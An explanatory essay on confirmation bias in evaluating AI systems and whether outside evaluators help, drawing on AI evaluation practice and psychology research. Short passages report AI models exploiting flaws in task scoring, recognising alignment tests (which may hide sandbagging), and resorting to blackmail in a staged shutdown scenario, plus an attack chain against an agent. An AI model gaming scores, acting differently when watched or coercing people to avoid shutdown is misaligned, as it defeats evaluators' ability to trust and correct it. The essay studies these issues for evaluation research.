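# Whether independent evidence sources reduce confirmation bias in the evaluation of AI systems

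## How AI systems are evaluated and who does it

An AI evaluation is a structured attempt to find out what a system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards prevent. The companies that develop these systems rely on evaluations to decide whether to release a new model and with what restrictions. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the usual pattern as a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting that ends in a decision about release.

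The people who test AI systems usually start with an expectation. They may have trained the model or know how its predecessor scored, and often a launch date is already set. Confirmation bias means seeking, reading or weighing evidence in a way that favours what one already believes, and an evaluator can do this in good faith. A common remedy is to have an outside evaluator, a person or body that does not work for the developer, assess the system or the developer's claims about it. Whether this works depends a good deal on how people carry out an evaluation, so it helps to follow one from start to finish.

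### One evaluation, from claim to conclusion

Suppose a developer's written policy bars the release of any model that can break into computer networks on its own, above a stated level of skill, until stronger safeguards are ready. The safety team expects the new model to fall below that threshold because the last one did so comfortably. If the team is right, the model will launch next month. This example is invented, but the situation is ordinary. In its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that neither of the models covered reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and on that basis it kept its existing safeguards.

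The team first has to state the claim it is testing. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes claims about what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance, about how well safeguards hold, and about how models compare. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators in its *Best Practice* guidance to define precisely, in advance, what they mean to measure. The team already has discretion at this step, because "break into computer networks" could mean one badly defended server or a hardened company network that defenders are monitoring. A model might manage the first and fail the second.

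The team then chooses the tasks. It cannot test the model on real companies, so it uses proxy tasks. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that many of the core assumptions behind AI evaluations cannot currently be well justified. These assumptions include that proxy tasks are valid and that evaluators have thought of every relevant threat. If the tasks are public, the model may also have seen them in training, which inflates its score. The US standards agency NIST started a programme in 2026 that tests models on data they have not seen, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Broken tasks, such as those with a missing file or a wrong answer key, lower the score. Someone has to decide which tasks are broken, and people tend to look for broken tasks more after a surprising result than after an expected one.

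A language model by itself only produces text. To let it attack a practice network, the testing team builds a harness, which is the software that provides the model's tools, memory and prompts and sets limits on time or cost. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its practice networks when the harness condensed the record of earlier work, so that the model kept the important information during long tasks. In a test by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words in which models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the highest limit. A team can choose to stop at 10 million tokens without breaking any rule, but that choice makes a low score more likely.

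Elicitation is the effort spent on getting a model to perform as well as it can. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives examples: prompting the model to split a problem into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating many answers and keeping the best, or having several copies of the model criticise one another. According to research the institute cites, such techniques improve performance about as much as multiplying the computing power used in training by five to twenty. The International Network suggests splitting the tasks into a handful for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run, so that evaluators don't tune a model to the questions that determine its score. There is no comparable rule of thumb for when to stop trying to improve the result. When a model scores low, a team that expected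 this has little reason to spend another week on prompts, while a team that expected a high score would probably look for a bug.

Grading often requires judgment, though for some tasks a program can check whether the model captured the right file. For others, the record is read by a person or by a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output or actions. The International Network advises evaluators to check a model judge against human graders on a representative sample. Apparent successes may also need a second look, as they did when the nonprofit evaluator METR tested GPT-5.4. METR reports a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring, and according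 to OpenAI, the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting those successes.

The team also has discretion over how to combine results. Suppose the model solves a certain kind of task one time in five. It scores 20% if the team counts single attempts, but about 67% if the team gives credit when at least one of five independent attempts succeeds.

The last step is to write the conclusion. If a model solved 45 of 100 tasks and the policy's threshold is 50, the team could write that the model is below the threshold, or that it scored 45 with this harness and this budget and might do better with more. OpenAI recommends reporting the score as a lower bound when evaluators have pushed as far as they feasibly can and performance is still improving. The model's own behaviour can also make the result harder to interpret. Apollo Research, another evaluator, told GPT-5.5 in effect that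 high scores might lead to the removal of its abilities or block its deployment, to see whether it would underperform on purpose. The model kept answering correctly, but Apollo found signs in 52% of those samples that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison runs, so the good behaviour may partly reflect the model's awareness of the test.

Preregistration can remove some of these choices from a team that hopes for a particular result. The evaluators write down, review and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they start work with the model. The International Network counts this as best practice.

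Testers can also lean towards finding danger. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* (2025) describes how Anthropic researchers gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed both a plan to shut the model down and an affair, and then removed the models' other options until only blackmail remained. A UK AISI report of July 2025 criticised many such tests for lacking hypotheses and control conditions. The researchers defended their approach by saying that one finds the worst behaviour by looking for it. That is a fair defence of the claim that a model can blackmail someone, but it gives much weaker support to any claim about how often models would do so.

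### Who runs the tests

In a first-party evaluation, the developer's own staff do the work. In a contracted evaluation, the developer pays an outside body to do it. In a third-party evaluation, strictly speaking, the outside body takes no payment from the developer, but the industry uses the term more loosely. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments by their purpose, to confirm or add evidence to claims about safety, without specifying who pays.

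AI companies' own teams usually see a model first and know it best. Outside the companies, the best-known evaluators are small research organisations, most of them nonprofits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. According to NPR, METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it said in one of its reports that access to unreleased models and free use of the companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them.

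Governments have their own evaluators, chiefly UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. Both work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a case in which CAISI's team found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and at first judged them useless to an attacker. The team then combined them with an attack on the AI itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. If the team had stopped at its first judgment, it would have reported a much milder problem.

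Commercial firms make up a growing part of the field. Vals AI, a startup that builds industry-specific tests, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026, according to CNBC. The consulting firm Accenture is working inside Anthropic through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic pays for that work directly, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) notes that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. Anthropic has said that it would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term.

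Some evidence comes from outside these groups. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, which OpenAI described as the first exercise of its kind. Outside researchers and ordinary users also find faults after release. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting such faults and found that people who discover one often do not know where to report it.

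In the newest arrangement, embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the developer for a limited time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce plans to spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Checking the evaluations themselves addresses concerns about confirmation bias more directly than producing another score on the same tasks would.

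Outside evaluators work within limits largely set by the developer. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days of access to GPT-6 Astra before its release but got four. Under the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. With so little time, an evaluator will find it hard to elicit more capability from a model than the developer did. Still, outsiders sometimes interpret the evidence differently from the developer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

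### Error that averages out and error that does not

Assessments are reliable if they agree when repeated, and valid if they measure what they are meant to measure. Random error scatters results on both sides of the truth, but bias pushes them all the same way, so biased assessments can be reliable without being valid.

If the developer's model can in fact solve 60% of a large pool of hacking tasks, it is well over the policy's line of 50%. When the team tests it with a sound harness on 100 tasks drawn at random from the pool, chance typically moves the score by about five points up or down, and fewer than 2 runs in 100 would score under 50. A harness that loses the model's early notes on long tasks could reduce the share it solves to 45%. Scores would still typically vary by about five points, but around 45, and about 82 runs in 100 would fall under the line.

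More testing makes this worse. With 10,000 tasks, the scatter shrinks to half a point and practically every run falls below the line, so the runs agree closely but are all wrong. Statisticians have good tools for measuring the scatter. In AI 800-3, NIST tested a statistical model on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that it often measures the uncertainty in scores more precisely than current techniques. But no calculation on the scores alone will recover the missing 15 points, so somebody has to examine the harness.

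### How far a result should move a reader

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, has a short form that uses it:

**odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio**

Suppose a reader puts the odds that the model is below the threshold at 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. For simplicity, assume the model can solve either 30% of the task pool, which would put it below the threshold, or 60%, which would put it above. The model then scores under 50 on 100 tasks. A model at 30% would almost always score that low. With the sound harness, a model at 60% would do so in about 1.7% of runs, so the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.017, or roughly 60. This raises the odds to 180 to 1 and the probability to more than 99%.

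With the faulty harness, a model at 60% scores under 50 in about 82% of runs. The ratio is 1 divided by 0.82, or about 1.2, so the probability rises only from 75% to 79%. A working harness and a faulty one can both produce a score of 45 out of 100. A team that does not know its harness is faulty will report near certainty when the score should barely change its estimate, and if it expected a low score, little will prompt it to check the harness.

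An outside evaluator might catch the fault by building a different harness or distrusting a result that the developer found natural. Or it might reuse the developer's harness, run it for four days, and report 45 again. The question is whether adding or requiring independent sources of evidence reduces confirmation bias, in the sense that conclusions follow the truth more closely, or only adds more opinions. The answer depends heavily on what "independent" means, because an evaluator can take no money from the developer and still share its expectations, methods or mistakes.

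## Confirmation bias in testing and auditing

Nickerson's *Confirmation Bias* (1998), a review of the psychological evidence, showed that confirmation bias takes many forms. Sorting these forms by when they occur is useful for AI evaluation. They can occur when evaluators choose tests, decide when to stop testing, interpret the results, and remember or report them.

A team that thinks a model can break into only badly defended servers might test it only on servers like that. If the model succeeds, the result fits the team's belief, but the team doesn't learn whether the model could also break into well-defended ones.

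Deciding when to stop testing can do as much damage. Suppose a model is above a danger threshold but scores below it by chance in one run out of five. A team that reports its first run will wrongly clear the model 20% of the time. If the team instead treats a high score as a probable glitch, reruns the test up to twice, and accepts the first low score, it will wrongly clear the model 49% of the time. Each run was sound, and the team may sincerely think it was being careful.

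People can interpret an ambiguous record differently. If a model stalls halfway through an attack, one reader may conclude that it can't complete the attack, and another that it nearly can. Whoever later writes the report can easily forget or leave out a run that looked like a fluke.

### Wason's number task

The best-known demonstration of the bias, *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960), concerns how people choose tests and decide when to stop testing. Wason gave 29 psychology students the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them they fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each choice, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it.

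The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Most students thought of something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. A student with that idea might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear both times that the numbers fit. But 1, 4, 9 would also have fit. Every set that goes up by two is in increasing order, so a student who tested only such sets would never hear a "no".

Only six of the 29 students announced the right rule on their first attempt. Another 22 announced a wrong rule, and one never announced any. Before their first announcement, the six had tried an average of eight sets, while the 22 had averaged fewer than four. Fifteen of the 22 had tried no sets that conflicted with the reasons they had written down. For 18 of the 22, the reason they gave for their first set became all or part of the rule they announced.

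One 19-year-old tried 8, 10, 12; 14, 16, 18; 20, 22, 24; and 1, 3, 5, then announced that each number is two more than the one before. When Wason told her this was wrong, she tried 2, 6, 10 and 1, 50, 99 and announced that the middle number is the average of the other two. Two sets later she announced that the gaps between the numbers are equal, which is almost the same rule in different words. She announced one more wrong rule before she tried 1, 4, 9 and got the answer, after 17 minutes. Several other students also reworded a rule that Wason had just rejected and seemed to think they had a new one. Wason compared this to magical thinking, in which people can always blame a failed spell on its pronunciation.

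Hearing that they were wrong helped some of the students. Of the 22 who had announced a wrong rule, ten got it right at the next attempt, nine announced another wrong rule, and three made no further announcement. This feedback was an unusually good outside check because Wason knew the answer, whereas an outside evaluator of an AI system does not. Wason pointed out that in real life no authority tells us whether our inferences are right, and we can only check them against the evidence.

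Wason's task was somewhat misleading. He acknowledged that students used to number puzzles might have assumed that 2, 4, 6 allowed only one right answer, and that the true rule might have seemed too trivial to consider. But he argued that the important finding was the students' strategy, which tended to keep them from the right answer. That is true of this task, but whether the strategy is bad in general depends on how often real problems resemble it.

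### What positive tests find and what they miss

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that the students were following a positive test strategy, which means testing a hypothesis by trying cases where it predicts a positive result. People can do this without wanting to protect their hypothesis. A positive test can also prove a hypothesis wrong, but whether it can in a particular case depends on how the hypothesis differs from the truth.

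Suppose a tester believes that a model can solve only equations whose coefficients (the fixed numbers in the equation) are whole numbers. A positive test would be an equation the tester expects the model to solve, such as 3x + 5 = 20. A negative test would be one with fractions, such as x/2 + 3/4 = 11/4, which the tester expects the model to get wrong.

Suppose the model can solve equations with fractions as well as whole-number ones, so the tester's belief is too narrow. The model will solve every whole-number equation it gets, so even a thousand of them would not reveal the mistake, while one equation with fractions would. Wason's students were in the same position.

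Now suppose that the model can solve whole-number equations only when the numbers are below 100, so the tester's belief is too broad. Equations with fractions won't reveal the mistake, because the model fails them just as the tester expects. A positive test with large numbers, such as 4,817x + 2,306 = 98,646, will reveal it, but a tester who thinks to run positive tests only with small numbers will still miss it.

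| What the model can solve | Result of whole-number tests | Result of tests with fractions |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds (belief too narrow) | The model solves them all, and the mistake stays hidden | The model solves them, which exposes the mistake |
| Only whole numbers below 100 (belief too broad) | The model fails on large numbers, which exposes the mistake | The model fails, and the mistake stays hidden |
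| Both kinds, but only without squares or higher powers (belief partly right) | The model fails if there is a square, which exposes the mistake | The model succeeds if there is no square, which exposes the mistake |

For dangerous capabilities, a belief that is too narrow is usually the worse mistake, because the model can do more than the tester thinks. Positive tests are bad at finding this mistake, but they do better with claims about safeguards. A developer's claim that its safeguards block every request for help with a weapon is more likely to be too broad. Trying many such requests is a positive test, and one request that gets through refutes the claim.

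Klayman and Ha noted that the common advice to try to prove yourself wrong can mean either testing cases where the hypothesis predicts a "no" or testing the cases most likely to refute it. These are the same cases in Wason's task, but they often differ elsewhere.

In a 1980 experiment that Klayman and Ha describe, Tweney and colleagues told people that every set of three numbers was either a "DAX" or a "MED". DAX was Wason's rule, and MED was everything else. People ran even fewer negative tests than usual, yet they did much better at finding the rule. They treated DAX and MED as separate hypotheses and ran positive tests of each, and a positive test of one was also a negative test of the other. An outside evaluator might help a developer in the same way, even if the evaluator is just as biased, but only if their expectations differ. If the developer expects a weak model and the evaluator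 expects a strong one, each will run tests that the other would have skipped.

### Why positive tests are often efficient

Klayman and Ha also defended the positive test strategy. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 harmful requests in a test pool get past a model's safeguards. A testing team thinks that role-play requests get through and others do not. The pool contains 500 role-play requests, and 300 of them get through.

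If the team tries a role-play request at random, there is a 40% chance that the safeguards block it, which would show that the theory is imperfect. If it tries one of the other 9,500 requests, the chance of finding a mistake in the theory is about 2%, because only 200 of them get through. A positive test (a role-play request) is therefore 19 times as likely to reveal a mistake as a negative test (any other request). Each group contains 200 mistakes, but there are only 500 role-play requests.

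More generally, let *p* be the share of all cases that have the property in question, here 5%. If the hypothesis picks out about the right number of cases, then:

**chance that a positive test finds a mistake ÷ chance that a negative test does = (1 − p) ÷ p**

Positive tests are better whenever *p* is below one half. Klayman and Ha thought most real questions meet this condition, because people usually investigate fairly rare things, such as a disease.

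In Wason's task, one contrary answer settled the matter. AI models often answer the same question differently on different runs, so a single failure is weaker evidence. Klayman and Ha therefore also worked out how far a noisy test should be expected to shift a tester's confidence that the hypothesis is the best available:

**expected shift = 2 × current confidence × (z − e)**

Here *z* is the overall chance of a contrary result, and *e* is the chance of a contrary result even if the hypothesis is the best available. Suppose the team is 50% confident, *z* is 40% and *e* is 10%. A contrary result should lower its confidence to 12.5%, and a supporting one should raise it to 75%, for an average shift of 30 percentage points. For a negative test where *z* is 2% and *e* is 1%, the average shift is one point. So with noisy tests, people can learn a good deal from results that support their hypothesis,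 if contrary results were also reasonably likely.

This is a good defence of the strategy, but its main limit is that positive and negative tests find different mistakes. In the example, positive tests find role-play requests that the safeguards block, while negative tests find the 200 other requests that get through unexpectedly, which matter much more for safety. Klayman and Ha made a similar point about a serious infectious disease, where missing a case is worse than treating a healthy person. It then makes sense to concentrate on people who have tested negative, even though few of them will be ill.

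The team can find the missing 200 with less work than searching through 9,500 requests. It can start from requests that have already got through and check whether they fit its theory, which two in five will not. This is one reason reports from ordinary users are valuable. The check doesn't work if the team's only examples are ones it found by using its theory, because all of those will fit.

The efficiency argument also assumes that the hypothesis is about as broad as the actual weakness. If the team's hypothesis covered only 50 requests and all 50 got through, no positive test could correct it, and the other 450 holes would stay open. An evaluator who underestimates what a model can do is likely to fall into Wason's trap in this way.

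A positive test provides no evidence if it would come out the same way whether or not the hypothesis is true. Klayman and Ha discuss experiments by Snyder, Swann and others in which people had to find out whether someone was an extrovert. The participants often chose questions like "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?" Introverts and extroverts give similar answers, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

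An auditor can make the same mistake with a client's explanation. Suppose a manufacturer's profit margin has jumped and the managers credit a shift towards premium products. The auditor checks the sales records and finds that premium sales did rise. But premium sales might well have risen even if the managers had also overstated the value of unsold stock, which raises reported profit too. Counting the stock would help tell these explanations apart, while checking another hundred invoices would not.

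### How people read evidence against their view

Auditors and reviewers mostly read evidence that someone else has gathered, so they are especially vulnerable to bias in interpreting it. In the classic experiment on this, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong, consistent views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not.

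The students saw the result of a study first. They then read about its methods, the criticisms of it and the researchers' replies, and rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was. The experimenters varied which research method went with which conclusion, so a preference for one method could not explain the ratings. Guess and Coppock (2020) reprint the averages, on a scale from −8 to 8:

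| Rating | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: the study that found deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: the study that found none | −1.8 | 0.1 |

People on each side rated the study that agreed with them more highly. This result has held up well. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found that people were substantially biased when judging essays on two controversial issues. Guess and Coppock repeated the original design online with 118 people in 2014, and the ratings differed in the same directions.

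Lord, Ross and Lepper's second and more famous conclusion, that mixed evidence pushes people further apart, has much weaker support. After reading both studies, supporters of the death penalty said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of it, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. But the students were reporting their own change of mind, and according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes before and after has found the two sides moving apart. The experiment also had no control condition, since every student read both studies. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence on each side, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they got. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) found that real polarisation happens after people read mixed evidence, but not often.

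People can think poorly of a study and still learn something from it. This suggests that a developer that dislikes an outside evaluator's finding may still take some account of it.

In the 1979 experiment, students on both sides reported moving toward a study's result when they had seen only the result. Their views diverged after they read the methods and criticisms. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) helps explain why. In two experiments, people spent longer on arguments that went against their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker. The details of a study give readers who dislike its result grounds for rejecting it. An AI evaluation has many such details, including the harness, the budget, the choice of tasks and the grading, and each has some weakness that a motivated reader could find. A reviewer who looks for these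 weaknesses only after an unwelcome score will reach a biased conclusion, even if the problems they list are real.

### Working software testers

We may not learn much about professionals from students solving puzzles. Software testing is closer to AI evaluation, because testers look for where a system fails. If a program asks for a date, entering 14 March is a positive test of the idea that the program works, while entering 31 February challenges that idea.

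*Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments in which people of varying expertise tended to test only the functions described in the specification, the document that sets out what a program should do. More expertise and more complete specifications only partly reduced this tendency. *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 2005), a review of this line of work, gives a ratio of about four tests designed to show that the program works for every one that challenges it.

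A ratio of four to one is not necessarily wrong. As with the harmful requests, the best ratio depends on where the faults are and how serious it would be to miss them. The source of the tests is more worrying. Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994), in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, had testers talk aloud while they worked and found that the specification drove their hypotheses. When skilled computer scientists had no specification, they invented one and still mostly ran positive tests.

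AI systems have no full specification, but developers publish claims about what a model can do and which threats they have considered. An outside evaluator who works from these claims may test little else. A longer list of claims would help somewhat, just as more complete specifications helped the software testers.

Calikli and Bener (2010), in *Empirical analyses of the factors affecting confirmation bias*, tried to measure whether biased people produce worse software. They gave Wason's number task and a set of written logic problems to 36 employees of a large European telecommunications company and 28 graduate students. One of the problems shows four cards marked D, K, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must choose which cards to turn over to check that every card with a D has a 3 on the other side. The correct choice is D and 7, because a D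 behind the 7 would break the rule, but people commonly choose D alone, or D and 3.

Calikli and Bener then followed ten releases of the company's customer service software during 2009. Most files had several authors, so they identified 124 groups of developers and calculated the percentage of each group's files that contained defects. The groups' test results accounted for about 42% of the variation in that percentage.

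This figure probably overstates the effect of bias. The 124 groups were overlapping combinations of fewer than 20 developers, so they provide much less independent information than 124 separate groups would. The statistical model also used 15 measures, some of which, such as speed and accuracy on logic problems, may reflect general reasoning ability as much as bias. The data are correlational and come from a single project.

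Testers who reported more bugs than average showed more signs of bias in the number task, the opposite of what Calikli and Bener had expected. The same testers also let more defects through to customers, with a correlation of 0.82 between bugs reported and defects missed. In *Empirical Analysis of Factors Affecting Confirmation Bias Levels of Software Engineers*, Calikli and Bener (2015) summarise their earlier work as showing that testers with more bias overlook more defects. That may be right, but as they recognised in 2010, some testers may have had worse code to test, which would give them more bugs to report and also more to miss.

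Experience does not seem to protect much against confirmation bias. For a related study, *Confirmation Bias in Software Development and Testing*, Calikli, Arslan and Bener (2010) tested 88 people at four companies and a university. They concluded that people with stronger skills in logic and hypothesis testing were less biased, regardless of years in the job. Teasley and colleagues did find that expertise helped somewhat, but expertise is not the same as years of work. On this evidence, a developer that hires an experienced outside evaluator shouldn't assume that experience has removed the bias.

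### Errors that look similar

Several other problems can produce the same one-sided report as confirmation bias, and they call for different remedies.

A conflict of interest exists when someone stands to gain from a particular result. It does not always cause error, and confirmation bias can occur without it. For example, an evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still be biased by reading the developer's own estimate before starting work. Ending payments from developers and hiding their estimates from evaluators therefore address separate problems.

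Motivated reasoning is closer to confirmation bias, because people reason towards a conclusion they want. Often they want and expect the same thing, as when a team expects a model to pass and wants to launch it. But wishes and expectations can differ. A researcher who is convinced that a model is dangerous may keep finding danger, even if they would be relieved to be wrong. Wishes and expectations both seem to cause bias. According to *When beliefs yield*, people resist evidence partly to protect their sense of who they are. The entry *Confirmation bias* on behavioraleconomics.com cites Nickerson for the point that the bias also has causes that involve no motive, such as relying too heavily on early information.

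Selective publication can mislead readers even if every evaluator is unbiased. Suppose ten teams test a model whose true score is exactly at a threshold. About five will score it below the threshold and five above. If only the low scores are published, the teams will appear to agree that the model falls below the threshold, although no individual result is distorted. A rule requiring all results to be published will help, but better testing will not. Random error, unlike selective publication, averages out across tests.

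The hardest case is the justified discounting of surprising results. People who have good reason for a belief should be suspicious of evidence against it, because a fault in the test may be the likelier explanation. So low ratings for unwelcome studies, like those in the 1979 experiment, are not proof of bias by themselves. Some numbers show how much suspicion is reasonable. Suppose that one model in ten can carry out a certain attack, that one test in five is faulty, and that a faulty test gives either answer at random. Out of 100 models, each with its own test, the results would look like this on average:

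| Test result | From sound tests | From faulty tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can carry out the attack | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| The model cannot | 72 | 10 | 82 |

When a test gives the surprising result, that the model can carry out the attack, there is a 56% chance that the test is faulty, compared with 12% when it gives the expected result. An evaluator is therefore right to trust the surprising result less, but it should still raise its estimate of the probability that the model can carry out the attack from 10% to 50%. This is because the model can do so in 9 of the 18 surprising cases (8 from sound tests and, on average, one where a faulty test happened to be right). An evaluator that stays at 10% because the test was "probably broken" is biased.

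In the table, a team that investigates only surprising results can find at most 10 of the 20 faulty tests. Each investigation is reasonable, since more than half of the tests with surprising results are faulty. But the other 10 faulty tests gave the results the team expected, and to find any of them, the team has to check some results that nobody doubts.

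## Confirmation bias in people and models that judge AI

Studies of students solving number puzzles and testers working from software specifications can show how confirmation bias works, but these participants were not judging AI systems. A few recent experiments have studied people and models that judge AI. In several of these experiments, the evaluators could look up the facts for themselves, but this did little to reduce the bias.

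### People who check a model's answers

Researchers in scalable oversight study how people can check AI systems that are more knowledgeable than they are. The checkers often know the model's answer and that the model is usually right. *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how this knowledge affects their judgment.

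In the first, 192 people recruited through Prolific each answered four questions with two options, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants said how likely they thought each option was, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, and then revised their probabilities. The experimenters chose the questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

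On their own, participants were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. After talking to the model, they were right 71% of the time, but GPT-3.5 alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by copying its answers. Telling half of them about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning made no detectable difference.

Participants did worse than chance when the model was wrong, which the overall score does not show. Each participant had one such question, and 72 of the 192 (about 38%) answered it correctly, while random guessing would have given about half. Conversation typically multiplied the odds that people gave to the model's answer by about 4.5 when the answer was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong. So people could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but the wrong ones still tended to persuade them.

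Of the 72 who overcame a wrong answer, 20 did so partly by luck, because GPT-3.5 switched to the right answer during the conversation. Another 40 caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably not work against a model whose mistakes are consistent with one another or that is good at deceiving people.

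The experimenters also tried a remedy in which half the participants read two arguments by the model, one for each option, before the conversation. These participants moved less towards the model's answer, multiplying its odds by about 2.9 instead of 5.0, and they were more often right when the model was wrong. But the planned tests showed no overall gain in accuracy, and the participants' final probabilities were somewhat further from the truth on average. When a model is right three times in four, trusting it is a good policy, so reducing trust in all its answers makes people less accurate when it is right. That loss may well be acceptable to an evaluator who wants to find the model's errors.

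In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people working with a model beat both people alone and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts for the version of their paper published in 2026. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and people who sent none did best. This could be because hard questions lead to longer conversations, but it is also consistent with people answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest, without really checking its answers. That strategy will help less as models improve, because there will be fewer questions that a person can answer and the model cannot.

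### When research makes people more confident in a wrong answer

The second experiment gave people more time and let them consult outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question they gave an initial probability, read an answer by GPT-4, and gave a second probability. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave a final probability. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Its actual score was 75%. Half the participants also received six questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research into its answer.

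After doing the research, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This was true with and without the guiding questions, and also in a second wave of participants who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. The whole process did help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because from start to finish the odds they gave to GPT-4's answer rose about twice as much when it was right as when it was wrong.

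The guiding questions did not help either. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not. The questions made people a little less willing to trust GPT-4 when it was right, but no less willing when it was wrong.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored only 50% and 58%. The group was tiny and the experimenters did not assign people to it at random, so the comparison cannot show that GPT-4's answers held the best researchers back. But it suggests that the answers pulled people towards GPT-4's own score. A developer who commissions several evaluations and gives every evaluator the same preliminary finding might see similar agreement and could easily mistake it for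 confirmation.

The participants' explanations help show what went wrong. Recchia and colleagues quote several who concluded that GPT-4 was right because they had found nothing that specifically contradicted it. One of them researched a wrong answer and thought it would have been reasonable to give that answer 100%. Another used the guiding questions to check whether the research agreed with GPT-4, and found that it did.

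This is the positive test strategy, and it is weak here because most of a wrong answer can be true. Suppose an answer about surgery makes five factual statements, exactly one of which would be false if the answer were wrong. A reader checks four and finds them all true. If she picked the four at random, her confidence that the answer is right should rise from 75% to about 94%, because she would have missed a false statement only one time in five. But if the false statement is always the one that only a surgeon could check, she would have found the other four true either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her confidence should stay at 75%. Something like this probably happened to many of the participants. Subject experts thought that only 39% of the guiding questions for the 12 problems GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

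People can become more confident in a wrong answer without being biased. If a source is usually reliable and a reasonable search turns up nothing against it, a rational person will trust it a little more, even when it is wrong. People would be biased if they became more confident than their searches justified. The explanations suggest that some did, but the experiment did not measure how many. It also had no randomly assigned group that did the research before seeing GPT-4's answer, so it could not show how much harm came from seeing the answer early. The evidence is therefore strong that research does not reliably lead people to reject a wrong answer they have already seen, but weaker that confirmation bias is the main reason.

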